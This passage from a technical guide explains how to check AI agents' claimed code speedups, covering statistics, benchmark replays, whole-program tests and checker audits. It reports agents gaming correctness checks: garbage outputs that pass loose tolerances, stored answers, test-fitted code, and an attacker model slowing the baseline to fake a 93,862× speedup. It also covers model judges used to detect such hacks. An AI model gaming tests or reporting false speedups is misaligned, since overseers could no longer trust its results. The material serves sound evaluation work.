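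For other tasks, arithmetic sets the limit. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100. This requires about 137 billion operations, which take about 0.14 milliseconds at 990 trillion operations a second. Moving the three matrices takes only about 0.03 milliseconds, so the limit is 0.14 milliseconds. Real programs rarely get close to it because they don't use the hardware perfectly. The lab advises a closer look at any kernel that seems to reach the limit exactly.

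Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), from a company that uses agents to write kernels, shows how useful this can be. One of its agents combined a matrix multiplication, a dropout step (which randomly zeroes some values) and a softmax in one kernel for AMD's MI300X. The kernel passed the correctness check and was timed at 0.020 milliseconds, a speedup of 104.89×. The weight matrix alone has 16,384 by 16,384 numbers, or about 1.07 gigabytes at four bytes each. The MI300X reads at most 5.3 terabytes a second, so just reading the weights should take at least 0.2 milliseconds, ten times as long as the time recorded for the whole kernel.

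Wafer investigated because the number looked wrong. The kernel had requested 65,792 bytes of the chip's fast shared memory, 256 more than were available. The version of AMD's software used in the test ran it anyway, and the output was garbage. As with the earlier softmax kernels, the garbage passed the check because the correct values, about 0.00006, were far below the tolerance of 0.001. A newer version of the software blocked the kernel from running.

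Wafer already ran each kernel several times to look for work hidden on other streams, but compared only the run times. It now also requires the outputs to be bit-for-bit identical, as Shah and Shrestha's checker does. This catches the fault because the garbage output varied from run to run. The check would also reject some correct kernels, because their rounding varies with the order in which GPU threads finish. A kernel that returned the same wrong numbers every time would still pass.

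A ceiling is reliable only if the estimate of the required work is accurate. The memory limit assumes the data has to come from main memory, but a small input can stay in the processor's cache between repetitions, so a legitimate kernel may beat the limit. Clearing the cache before each call avoids this. The arithmetic limit has to use the peak rate for the number format the kernel actually uses.

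The evaluator should also count only the operations the answer requires, which may be fewer than the reference performs. For the diagonal matrix, a full multiplication at 4,096 by 4,096 takes 137 billion operations, but scaling each row by one number takes about 17 million. An evaluator that based its speed limit on the full multiplication could reject the correct kernel's running time as physically impossible.

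Luo and colleagues report an even larger speedup that has a sound explanation. It comes from an operation that scores the tokens (pieces of text) in a sequence and picks the 2,048 with the highest scores. Their kernel averages 1,101 times the speed of PyTorch, about the same as the false speedup they got from stored outputs. When a sequence has 2,048 tokens or fewer, all of them will be picked, so the kernel returns them without computing any scores, while PyTorch's version still computes every score.

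## Repeating the measurement in whole programs and on other machines

A correct program can beat its baseline in a fair test and still be of little use. The speedup may be due to chance, depend on the computer, or affect only a small part of a much larger program. To check for these problems, the evaluator repeats the measurement on the same machine, then on another machine and inside the whole program.

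### Repeated runs and a rank test

The same program takes a slightly different time on every run, partly because other processes compete for the processor and its cache. Suppose a baseline and a candidate each run five times, with these times in milliseconds:

- baseline: 10.0, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6, 12.0
- candidate: 9.9, 10.1, 10.3, 10.5, 10.7

The averages are 10.64 and 10.3, which gives a speedup of 1.03×. But without one slow baseline run, both averages would be 10.3. The medians are 10.4 and 10.3, a speedup of only 1.01×.

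Even that could be luck. The Mann–Whitney test compares every candidate run with every baseline run and counts how often the candidate is faster, which here is 15 times out of 25. If the two programs were equally fast, their runs could be interleaved in 252 equally likely ways, and the candidate would win at least 15 comparisons in 87 of them, or 35% of the time. The probability of it winning all 25 by chance would be 1 in 252, or 0.4%. Because the test uses only the order of the times, one extreme run has little influence.

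For HPCAgent-Bench, Budanaz and colleagues time each candidate on four inputs, with five runs per input, and calculate the speedup from the medians. They count a speedup or slowdown only if a statistical test gives a probability below 10%, which requires at least 20 of 25 comparisons to favor the faster program. Otherwise they record 1× for that input. The rule changed only 215 of 8,764 results, so most of the measured differences were larger than the noise.

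The 10% threshold is lenient. A candidate exactly as fast as its baseline would be credited with a false speedup on about 7.5% of inputs. Most of these speedups would be tiny, but an agent that keeps the fastest of many versions will tend to keep one that measured fast by chance, so the evaluator should time the chosen version again and ignore the earlier times.

A rank test can't correct for a steady change in the machine's speed. If the processor heats up and slows down while the evaluator runs the baseline five times and then the candidate five times, the candidate will look slower than it is. Liu and colleagues avoid this in *Accelerate Bench* by alternating runs of the two programs.

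### "Faster" programs that were not faster

EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury are benchmarks of short Python functions. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that is supposed to be faster. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran both solutions 30 times on 1,538 tasks. Only 94 of the supposedly faster solutions (6.11%) were faster at the 5% significance level.

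These solutions came with the benchmarks, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents' claims fail. About two thirds of the tasks are from EffiBench, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the faster solutions.

Le and colleagues tested only for speedups, so the other 1,444 solutions include any that were slower, failed a test or ran out of time. There were probably many of these, because 92 of the 94 solutions that passed the 5% threshold did so by a wide margin. If all 1,444 had been exactly as fast as the ordinary solutions, about 70 would have passed by chance, mostly by narrow margins.

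The researchers read 308 of the pairs that showed no significant speedup to find out why. In 99 of them, the second solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those the two programs were identical. The other 209 had a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small for it to matter. For example, one task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The ordinary solution tries every group of three, while the faster one goes through only the pairs. The longest test list has six numbers, which gives 20 groups of three and 15 pairs. A list of 1,000 numbers would give about 166 million groups of three and about half a million pairs.

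If the input is too small to produce a measurable difference, more runs won't reveal one. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of 1,345 tasks that had shown no speedup now showed one.

### Replaying human patches

Like GSO, the benchmarks SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency take their tasks from real code repositories. Each task in the three benchmarks includes a reference patch, a human developer's change that made the code faster. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. They checked whether each patch was faster than the original code in all 12 runs, and whether it met its benchmark's rule for selecting tasks in all of them.

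| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

The GSO result of 39 out of 102 is less alarming than it looks. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2× on every selected test, and most of the patches that broke this rule were still faster every time. Passing 12 replays in a row is also hard. A patch with an independent 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time.

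SWE-Perf has a more serious problem, since about two thirds of its patches were not even consistently faster. Its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but the gains were so small that a slight variation could erase them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains are small because SWE-Perf times the repositories' existing unit tests, which may barely use the improved code. The −0.03% comes from a cautious score that counts only the statistically supported part of a gain, so the typical raw gain is probably larger. Even so, an agent that matched the human developer on one of these tasks could easily appear to have achieved nothing.

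### A second machine

Agents often tune code for the machine they work on. Budanaz and colleagues took programs that agents had written on AMD's MI300A and graded them again on NVIDIA's GH200. They skipped programs that used features specific to the MI300A, which were 29% of the programs in C, 25% in HIP (AMD's language for GPU code), 4% in Triton and none in Fortran. Of the rest, between 93% and 99% were still correct, depending on the language.

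If the skipped programs counted as failures, only about 70% of the C and HIP programs would have worked on the second machine without changes. Whether they should count depends on the claim. A laboratory that owns only AMD machines doesn't need its code to run on NVIDIA machines, but a library that people download for many kinds of computers has to work on all of them.

The evaluator also has to time the baseline on the new machine, because a faster computer speeds up both programs. When Budanaz and colleagues did this on a GH200, the speedups of the C programs were on average 1.61 times as large as on the original machine. The agents' programs made better use of the GH200's 72 CPU cores than the baseline did. The improvements carried over well, and the kernels with the largest speedups on one machine mostly had the largest on the other.

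A speedup can depend as much on build and runtime settings as on hardware. Liu and colleagues replayed one agent's version of GROMACS, the molecular simulation program, with vector instructions turned on. It ran at 2.12 times the baseline's speed with four threads but only 0.71 times with one. In another case, an agent's fluid simulation took 1.5 seconds with four threads and 11 minutes with the default thread count, which came from the host computer's 192 processors. A reported speedup should come with the settings that produced it.

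### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 10 of them in one function. An agent makes that function 10 times faster, so it now takes 1 second. The other 90 seconds are unchanged, so the program takes 91 seconds and its speedup is 100/91, or 1.10×.

Amdahl's law gives the general formula. If a part takes a fraction f of the original running time and becomes s times faster, the speedup of the whole program is

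1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a function takes 10% of a program's running time (f = 0.1) and becomes 10 times faster (s = 10), the whole program's speedup is 1 / (0.9 + 0.01) = 1.10×. Even if the function took no time at all, the speedup would be only 1.11×. If the function had taken 80% of the running time, the same improvement would give 3.57×.

The formula also works as a check on claimed speedups. If an agent changed only a function that takes 10% of the time and reports that the program is 1.5 times faster, the speedup must have another cause, or the 10% is wrong. If the program never calls the improved function, f is zero and the program gets no faster. In one run that Liu and colleagues studied, an agent optimised a matrix multiplication routine and then noticed that the compiled program hadn't changed, because the application used a different routine. The agent then moved the optimisation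 to that routine.

The law assumes that the rest of the program takes the same time as before. In practice, a new part can slow down or crash the parts around it.

### Kernels inside complete models

*FASTKERNELS* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether fast kernels stay fast and correct in the AI models that use them. It divides 47 real models into single operations, combined operations and whole layers or blocks. The code for a layer calls the code for the operations inside it, as in vLLM and similar libraries. The baselines are the kernels these libraries already use, so they are harder to beat than ordinary PyTorch.

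Five agents first wrote each component separately, using standard code for everything it called. They produced 71 layers or blocks that were correct and at least as fast as the standard versions. Oliaro and colleagues then substituted each agent's own lower-level kernels, which had all passed the same test separately, and 26 of the 71 failed the correctness check. The speedup of one module, which Claude Code had written for an object-detection model, fell from 30.3× to 7.2×.

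The agents did better when they built from the bottom up, writing the layers last and using their own finished kernels. This produced 80 layers or blocks that were both correct and at least as fast as the standard versions, compared with 45 from the first approach.

In the next test, the kernels ran inside 11 complete models doing realistic work. Each agent had two sets of kernels, giving 110 combinations of set and model, and only 22 ran correctly without changes. Most failures with a known cause were compiler conflicts or crashes at input sizes the kernel tests had not covered. But some sets passed every kernel test and still ruined the model's output, including one that made an image generator produce only textures.

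After Oliaro and colleagues removed the faulty kernels, the best average speedup for complete models was 1.25×. Four of the agents had averaged between 1.6× and 6.6× on individual kernels. Amdahl's law explains part of the difference, because an average over kernels gives a rarely used kernel the same weight as one that takes up most of the running time. Removing the faulty kernels also removed any speedup they had contributed.

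Testing complete models also changed the ranking of the agents. On separately tested layers, Claude Code averaged 4.74× and KDA, which adds planning and review to the same Claude model, averaged 3.05×. But after the removals, KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models, while Claude Code's worked in only six.

### Small errors that add up

A tolerance that is reasonable for one kernel may be too loose for a program that runs a hundred of them in a row. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, and each step multiplies the previous result by a number that is 1% too high, which passes a 1% tolerance. The final answer is then 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times the correct value. If the errors were instead independent and equally likely to be high or low, they would partly cancel, and the final error would typically be about 10%.

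It is safer to work backwards from the error that users can accept in the final answer. If that is 1%, each of the 100 steps can be off by about 0.01% when the errors all go the same way, or about 0.1% when they are independent. Real programs also shrink some errors and magnify others, so the final output still needs its own check.

Even that check is not straightforward for a language model, because the model generates one token at a time, and a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it. This can happen even between two correct runs of the same code. Oliaro and colleagues therefore give the candidate the reference's text up to each point and count how often its next token differs from the reference's. They also run the standard code twice to see how much disagreement is normal.

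### Whole applications

In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu and colleagues give an agent a complete working application from the start, with eight hours to make it faster, and let it decide which parts to change. The agent can run a public test of the whole application as often as it likes. Afterwards, a separate program rebuilds the application and runs it on private inputs. It times the full workflow, excluding setup and compilation, so a faster kernel helps only as much as it shortens the total time.

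The final check covers everything the application is supposed to produce. For example, a simulation of air flowing around a wing must complete all 250 iterations and write five full snapshots of the flow. Some applications must also save a checkpoint, a file from which an interrupted run can continue, and then resume from it in a new process. An agent could save time by leaving data out of the checkpoint, and checking only the final answer might not reveal the omission.

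Sixteen agents each worked on 32 applications, which gave 512 results. Of these, 472 were correct, and 346 of the correct programs were at least 1.25 times faster than the baseline. The share of correct results was much higher than for the kernel sets in complete models, perhaps because these agents could test the whole application while they worked. The two experiments also differ in other ways. For example, these applications run on CPUs, while the kernels run on GPUs.

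Testing whole applications also reveals changes that work much better together. One agent sped up QiboTN, a quantum circuit simulator, partly by loading large software libraries only when the program needed them. On its own, this made the program 1.01 times faster, because the program always needed them anyway. A second change sent more circuits to a fast method that doesn't use those libraries. With that in place, loading the libraries on demand made the program about 6.4 times faster, and the two changes together made it almost ten times faster. An evaluator who tested each change alone would have badly underestimated the total speedup.

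### Running the agent again

Timing a finished program again shows how reliable its speedup is, but not whether the agent would do as well on a second attempt. Liu and colleagues measured both. When they timed the same programs again, the speedups typically varied by about 3%. Ten of 173 programs also switched between passing and failing the correctness check, seven of them because their errors were close to the tolerance. Results varied more when the agents started again from scratch. GPT-6 Astra's overall score, measured in percentage points of running time saved, had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between complete attempts, compared with about 1.5 when the researchers only regraded the same programs.

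Speedups on a single task can vary enormously between attempts. Budanaz and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B speed up a text-search program 20 times, and the results ranged from 0.51× to 99.5×, depending mainly on which algorithm the model chose. They calculate that comparing two agent set-ups on 40 kernels, with one attempt each, can reliably detect only speed differences of at least 1.3× to 2×, depending on the model. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which compares seven agent set-ups on 12 tasks, describes its single-run speedups as indicative rather than statistically precise.

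## Testing the checker and reviewing what passes

A checker is a program and can be wrong. An evaluator needs to know both its false accept rate (the share of wrong candidates that pass) and its false reject rate (the share of correct candidates that fail), because a checker that rejects everything has a false accept rate of zero. To measure these rates, the evaluator runs the checker on candidates already known to be correct or wrong and counts its mistakes on each group.

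False accepts do more damage when an agent can keep trying, as *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* points out. If each wrong program has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

### Known-good and known-bad answers

Shah and Shrestha wrote nineteen broken kernels, each using one trick. For example, one returns its input, one stores an old answer, one works at only a single size, and one moves the data to another device. An automated test confirms that the checker rejects all nineteen and accepts the correct reference. Shah and Shrestha ran this test before they audited anyone else's kernels.

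Shah and Shrestha also ran the checker on seven of their own kernels. The first attempt exposed a fault in one kernel, which accepted inputs whose dimensions didn't match its weights. They made both the kernel and its reference reject such inputs, and all seven kernels then passed. However, the checker skips any input that the reference rejects, so the test at other sizes no longer applied to this kernel. That test applied to only one of the seven, so the runs give little evidence about whether it wrongly rejects correct kernels. They had also used six of the seven to set the tolerances, so only the seventh tested the tolerances independently.

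A known-good answer can also show how much margin a tolerance leaves. Shah and Shrestha added errors of known size to correct outputs and found the point at which each test began to fail. That point should be above the rounding errors of a correct kernel and below the errors of a wrong one. This held for every tolerance they tested this way, though in one case the error the test had to catch was only 1.2 times the tolerance.

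Liu and colleagues ran fourteen control programs on two of the 32 tasks in *Accelerate Bench*. The checker accepted the four unchanged programs and the two with legitimate changes, and it rejected the eight invalid ones, each for the intended reason. For example, one task requires solving a system of equations for two sets of data, and a program that left out the second solution failed the check on output size.

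The other task generates text with a language model, saves a checkpoint and resumes from it. Its four invalid programs had passed an older set of tests on the model's attention code, and only the checks on the whole application caught them. One skipped a generation step and another saved the wrong position in the checkpoint. One of the legitimate changes compressed the checkpoint without losing data. It passed but ran at 0.894× the original speed, which is acceptable because a control for correctness doesn't need to be fast.

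### How much a perfect score proves

The arithmetic for random test inputs applies to controls too. If a checker rejects eight out of eight randomly chosen wrong answers, its false accept rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With nineteen out of nineteen, that upper limit falls to 15%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300 wrong answers, all rejected.

Even these limits hold only if the test answers resemble the mistakes agents make. Evaluators write broken programs with faults they already know about, then build checks for the same faults. Liu and colleagues therefore say that their controls don't estimate a false accept rate for the whole benchmark.

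*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) estimates a checker's error rates from 200 answers. Two people judged the answers without knowing which were supposed to be valid. Half of the answers came from deliberate attempts to break a valid one. Compared with the final human labels, the checker made two false accepts and two false rejects, an error rate of 2% for each. With so few errors, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

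The human reviewers also overturned about four of the 200 original labels, so the labels contained about as many mistakes as the checker made. A change meant to break an answer sometimes leaves it correct, so an evaluator who trusts the intended labels can mark the checker wrong when it correctly accepts such an answer. The reviewers initially disagreed with each other on 4% of the answers.

An evaluator can also test the controls by deliberately weakening the checker. If deleting the overlap rule from a job shop checker doesn't change the verdict on any control schedule, none of the controls was testing that rule. *VerifierBench* did this for 222 tasks by removing required checks or making conditions always pass. Its test cases exposed the weakness in all 1,410 combinations of task and change. Sometimes a second check rejected the same answer and hid the effect, so the researchers disabled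 that check too and reported those cases separately.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, changes the submitted program instead. A tool makes many small edits to the code the agent added, and the auditor reruns the tests after each one. If the tests still pass after an edit, they may not cover the behaviour it changed, so the auditor examines that behaviour first.

### Errors made by evaluators

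Agarwal and colleagues, who found that two wrong softmax kernels had passed KernelBench's check, also counted their own mistakes. In nineteen experiments they made ten measurement errors, and each led them to a confident but wrong conclusion before they caught the error. One made it look as if every kernel had cheated, when nothing had been tested. Another would have led them to report that nearly every Triton kernel failed to compile, because the test system couldn't run Triton.

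Two of the ten errors hid real gains, and Agarwal and colleagues had to fix both before they could see three speedups on convolutions. In one convolution test, the reference and the candidate started from different random weights, so correct kernels appeared to be off by 140%. In another, the error formula divided the difference by the correct value, or by 10⁻¹² if that value was smaller, so a difference of 0.1 where the correct value was zero counted as an error of 10¹¹. In a third case, a home-made timing loop left the GPU idle between runs, which let it slow down, and the researchers retracted a real speedup.

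Running a hand-written kernel known to be correct through the whole pipeline exposed four of the ten errors. This test takes little effort and should come first, because if the kernel fails, the evaluator knows the fault is in the test system. But it can only reveal cases where the checker rejects a correct answer. Finding the softmax problem would have required a known-bad answer, such as a tensor of zeros.

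*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* also reports mostly false rejects. Of its 28 checker defects, 24 made the checker reject correct work and two made it accept incorrect work. One warning sign was several independently written programs giving the same answer when the reference gave a different one. In one case, four programs gave the same area for a polygon whose sides crossed. The reference was right, because the code that generated the problem had repaired the polygon before measuring it. The grading code had not repaired it, so the benchmark was using two definitions of area. The matching answers were a good reason to investigate, but a majority vote would have picked the wrong area.

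### Reviewing the candidates that pass

A checker with low error rates will still pass some false speedups, so someone has to read at least part of the code. Reading every program is impractical in a large experiment, but automatic rules can help select which ones to read. Budanaz and colleagues flag programs that sleep, read a timer, use files or load other code while running. They also flag speedups above 2,000× on a CPU or 16,000× on a GPU, and any running time that would require the memory to move data at more than twice its maximum speed.

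These rules sent 54 of 10,633 submissions (0.5%) to manual inspection, including the two CPU programs that secretly used the GPU. The rules are easy to run and explain, but they catch only the behaviors they list. A program that first searches the part of a list where the test generator always hides the answer may do none of these things, and its speedup can look ordinary.

Model reviewers can look for a wider range of tricks. Shetty and Jain (2025) describe HackDetector, which reviews the patches that agents submit to GSO. For each patch, the system collects the relevant tests, the human expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short guide to what counts as cheating. GPT-5 then judges the case several times independently, and the system adopts the majority verdict.

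On average, HackDetector classified 30% of attempts as reward hacks, such as storing answers from earlier calls, fitting the code to the test data or deleting features. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. GSO also requires 95% of the expert's speedup, which filters out many of these remaining hacks. This requirement can also filter out honest attempts, so the 18% doesn't show what share of the credited solutions were hacks.

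Voting reduces mistakes that vary between readings. If each reading is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if GPT-5 consistently mistakes a legitimate technique for cheating, most of the votes will be wrong. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the detected hacks by hand and used them to improve the system. Checking only detected hacks exposes false alarms but not the hacks that HackDetector missed.

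*EvilGenie* has the same limitation. Gabor and colleagues read every solution that any of their detectors flagged and assumed the rest were honest, so their count of hacks is a minimum. To estimate what the detectors missed, an evaluator has to read a random sample of unflagged programs. If a sample of 60 contains no hacks, hacks probably make up less than 5% of all unflagged programs.

### Two judges and 453 kernels

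Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review the 453 kernels in KernelBench-Verified that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch with its fast mode on. Each model read the reference, the kernel and its measured speedup, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues then read those six and concluded that four were hacks and two were legitimate.

One of the four, by Gemini 3 Flash, starts with 32 groups of numbers, each scaled to length 1. The task is then to scale the whole list to length 1 by measuring its length and dividing by it. The kernel skips the measurement and divides by √32, which is correct unless a group contains only zeros. No test included such a group.

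The judges disagreed on 42 other kernels. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for differences in how they treat NaNs and other edge cases. Claude alone flagged eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as using incorrect algebra but staying within the tolerance on every test. These eight aren't among the four hacks because only kernels flagged by both judges counted, so four understates the number of wrong kernels among the survivors. Including the eight would raise the count to twelve, or 2.6%.

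The count also depends on how a hack is defined. One of the four kernels stops multiplying once its running product reaches zero, which gives the right answer for any finite input. Zhang and colleagues describe another kernel, which starts a network's memory at zero, as borderline.

### The case against model judges

Shah and Shrestha object that a model's verdict is a judgement, so its false accept rate has to be measured separately for each model and kind of program. Another researcher can rerun a fixed test and see exactly why a kernel failed.

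The explanations can be wrong even when the verdict is defensible. Claude wrote that the running-product kernel would leave incorrect zeros in a row whose product never reaches zero, but the loop stops only at zero, so it would finish such a row correctly. GPT-5.5 found the real difference from PyTorch, whose answer would change if a NaN or infinity came after the zero.

Model judges also flag legitimate specialisation. The two kernels that Zhang and colleagues cleared had loops written for the exact dimensions in the task, which is ordinary GPU programming. But the instructions told the judges to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs and "not just the specific shapes" in the test, which is a stricter rule than the benchmark's. Stating the permitted scope in the instructions would probably have prevented both mistakes.

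*When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes a case from METR's kernel-writing challenge, where Claude reviews submissions for cheating. A participant added a standard setting that helps a GPU work while it waits for memory, but the new kernel ran slightly slower than their earlier version. Claude's written review called the kernel legitimate, yet the system marked it as reward hacking and kept it off the leaderboard. The fault may have been in the code that turned the review into a decision.

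The main argument for model judges is that they notice things the tests miss, as Claude did with the incorrect algebra. They can also be precise. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks, and another model confirmed hacks on 323 of them. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no false alarms.

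A good compromise is to treat a flag as a lead and ask the judge for an input on which the program fails. The evaluator can then run the program on that input to check whether it fails, rather than rely on the judge's opinion. Zhang and colleagues propose something similar, in which a model reads each kernel and writes tests for its likely weaknesses. If the failing input has different dimensions, the evaluator still has to decide whether those are in scope. The method also doesn't catch a program that gives correct answers but manipulates the timing.

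### Why most flags can be wrong

How much to trust a reviewer's flag depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 1,000 fast candidates pass the tests and 50 of them (5%) are fake. The reviewer catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real speedups. Of the 64 flags, 45 are correct and 19 are wrong, so about 70% are right. The 936 unflagged candidates include 5 fakes.

The same reviewer looks very different when fakes are rarer or more common:

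| Fakes among 1,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Fakes among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 18% | 0.5 of 976 |
| 50 | 64 | 70% | 5 of 936 |
| 300 | 284 | 95% | 30 of 716 |

Better tests remove more fake speedups before review, so a larger share of the flags raised in review will be false alarms. If every flagged program were then rejected, most of the rejected programs would be honest. When fakes are common, most flags are correct, but more fakes also pass review.

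The five fakes missed among the 936 candidates in the first example could all be among the ten fastest, because a program that skips its work can report an enormous speedup. An evaluator who plans to publish the ten fastest should have a person read all ten, whether or not the reviewer flagged them.

If the evaluator knows the reviewer's error rates, the share of flagged candidates gives an estimate of the true share of fakes:

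true share = (flagged share − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

In the example, this is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.05, as it should be. For GSO's 30%, the same error rates would imply that 32% of attempts were hacks. If the false flag rate were 15%, the estimate would be only 20%. A single accuracy score is not enough for this calculation. For instance, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) scores detectors with macro F1, which combines both kinds of error and changes with the share of hacks in the sample.

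A second reviewer helps, but the evaluator has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Suppose two reviewers have the rates above and make independent mistakes. If a candidate is flagged only when both reviewers flag it, they would catch about 40 of the 50 fakes with almost no false alarms. If one reviewer's flag is enough, they would catch nearly all 50 but raise about 38 false alarms. The first rule suits automatic rejection, and the second suits a list for people to read. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, that list would have had 48 kernels, few enough to read. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because two models can make the same mistakes.

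### Attacking and repairing the checker

An evaluator can look for cheats before they appear by having one model attack the checker and another repair it. In Zhong and colleagues' method, the attacker tries to pass without doing the task. When it succeeds, the second model changes the checker to block that trick. The change is kept only if a legitimate solution passes the revised checker. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out.

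The attacker can read the checker's code, but later agents cannot. Access to the code helps a weak model find tricks that a stronger model might miss without it. One attacker exploited the fact that speedup is a ratio by slowing down the baseline, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862×. A model without the code made 49 attempts and never found that approach. Repairs to shared code apply to every task that uses it, so each trick needs fixing only once.

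Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench with Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and repairer. They then tested the result with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made 133 attacks based on published tricks, devised 49 of its own, and submitted honest solutions.

| Version of the checker | Published tricks that worked | New attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
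| After 5 rounds | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| After 5 rounds, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| After 13 rounds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After 13 rounds, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The unrelaxed versions stopped the new attacks but also rejected every honest solution, because the repairs had blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels. The researchers had missed this because, to save time, they checked each repair with a single reference solution that didn't use the function. They later had a model relax the rules that were too strict. After five rounds, the relaxed checker let most of the attacks through again, which showed that much of its apparent security had come from rejecting everything. After thirteen rounds, the relaxed checker still blocked every attack.

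An attack counted as successful only if its reported speedup was at least 12×. The researchers chose this limit to exclude some arguably legitimate programs that used lower precision. A fake 3× speedup would count as a failed attack, so the zeros don't show that the checker stops smaller fake speedups.

Stopping the tests when the attacker finds no new attacks is also risky. In one run, the attacker couldn't read the checker's code and repairs weren't shared between tasks. It found no new attacks after two rounds, but 52% of the attacks based on published tricks still worked.

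The results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a varied set of command-line tasks. The loop cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks based on published tricks from 50% to 39%. The share of honest solutions accepted fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though a model had tried to solve each task again after every repair. On one task, a new test compared the solution's calculations with a reference and rejected the usual remedy of adding a term to keep a model's weights small.

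Changing the checker can't fix some tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it so that nobody can recover the data. The checker runs in a container, an isolated environment without access to the underlying disk, so it can't distinguish this from ordinary deletion.

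## Proof for gains that tests cannot confirm

Some claims about a candidate algorithm need a proof because running it on test inputs can't confirm them. One is that the algorithm is right on every input. Another is that its running time grows more slowly than a rival's, if the difference appears only on inputs too large for any computer to hold.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The textbook way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven:

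- p₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₂ = (c + d)e
- p₃ = a(f − h)
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + b)h
- p₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- p₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅. The bottom row is p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. Expanding the brackets shows that these are the right entries. The top right one is

p₃ + p₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh

and the top left one is

(ae + ah + de + dh) + (dg − de) − (ah + bh) + (bg + bh − dg − dh) = ae + bg

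The bottom row works out the same way. The letters can stand for any numbers, so four short expansions prove that the method works for every pair of matrices.

The expansion never swaps the two factors of a product, so it also holds when the letters stand for blocks of a larger matrix, where ae and ea usually differ. A program can therefore cut a big matrix into four blocks, use the seven formulas on the blocks, and do the same inside each block. Doubling the matrix size then takes seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, so the total grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

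Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best, found a scheme for complex numbers that needs 48. A computer can check the scheme by expanding it. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries by a weighted sum of the second's, so it expands into up to 256 terms. Each entry of the answer combines the 48 products. If the scheme is correct, four of the 256 terms in that combination have a coefficient of 1 and the other 252 have a coefficient of 0. The 16 entries give 4,096 equations in total, which take well under a second to check.

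The check needs exact arithmetic. In floating point, a coefficient of 0.9999999 could be a rounded 1 or part of a scheme that is only approximately right. For some matrix sizes, approximate schemes need fewer multiplications than any known exact one. The check also has to keep the factors in order. Shmuel Winograd published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications too, but it relies on ab = ba, so a program can't use it on blocks. Software that treats ab and ba as equal would accept both schemes.

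Expanding the formulas can prove them correct, but it doesn't show that a program using them is faster. Strassen's formulas need 18 additions and subtractions where the textbook method needs four, and going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves 2%. The rounding errors in floating point also differ between Strassen's formulas and the textbook method. An evaluator still has to time the program and test its accuracy.

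### Proving that two programs agree

Most programs are harder to expand than a formula because they have loops, branches and numbers of limited size. Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly is similarly hard, so in 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, which means proving each translation correct after the compiler has produced it. An AI agent is even harder to prove correct than a compiler, but an evaluator can apply the same method to its output.

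Suppose a program averages two 32-bit whole numbers, a and b, and rounds down. It first copies them into 64 bits so that the sum can't overflow. An agent replaces it with a version that stays in 32 bits:

(a AND b) + (a XOR b)/2

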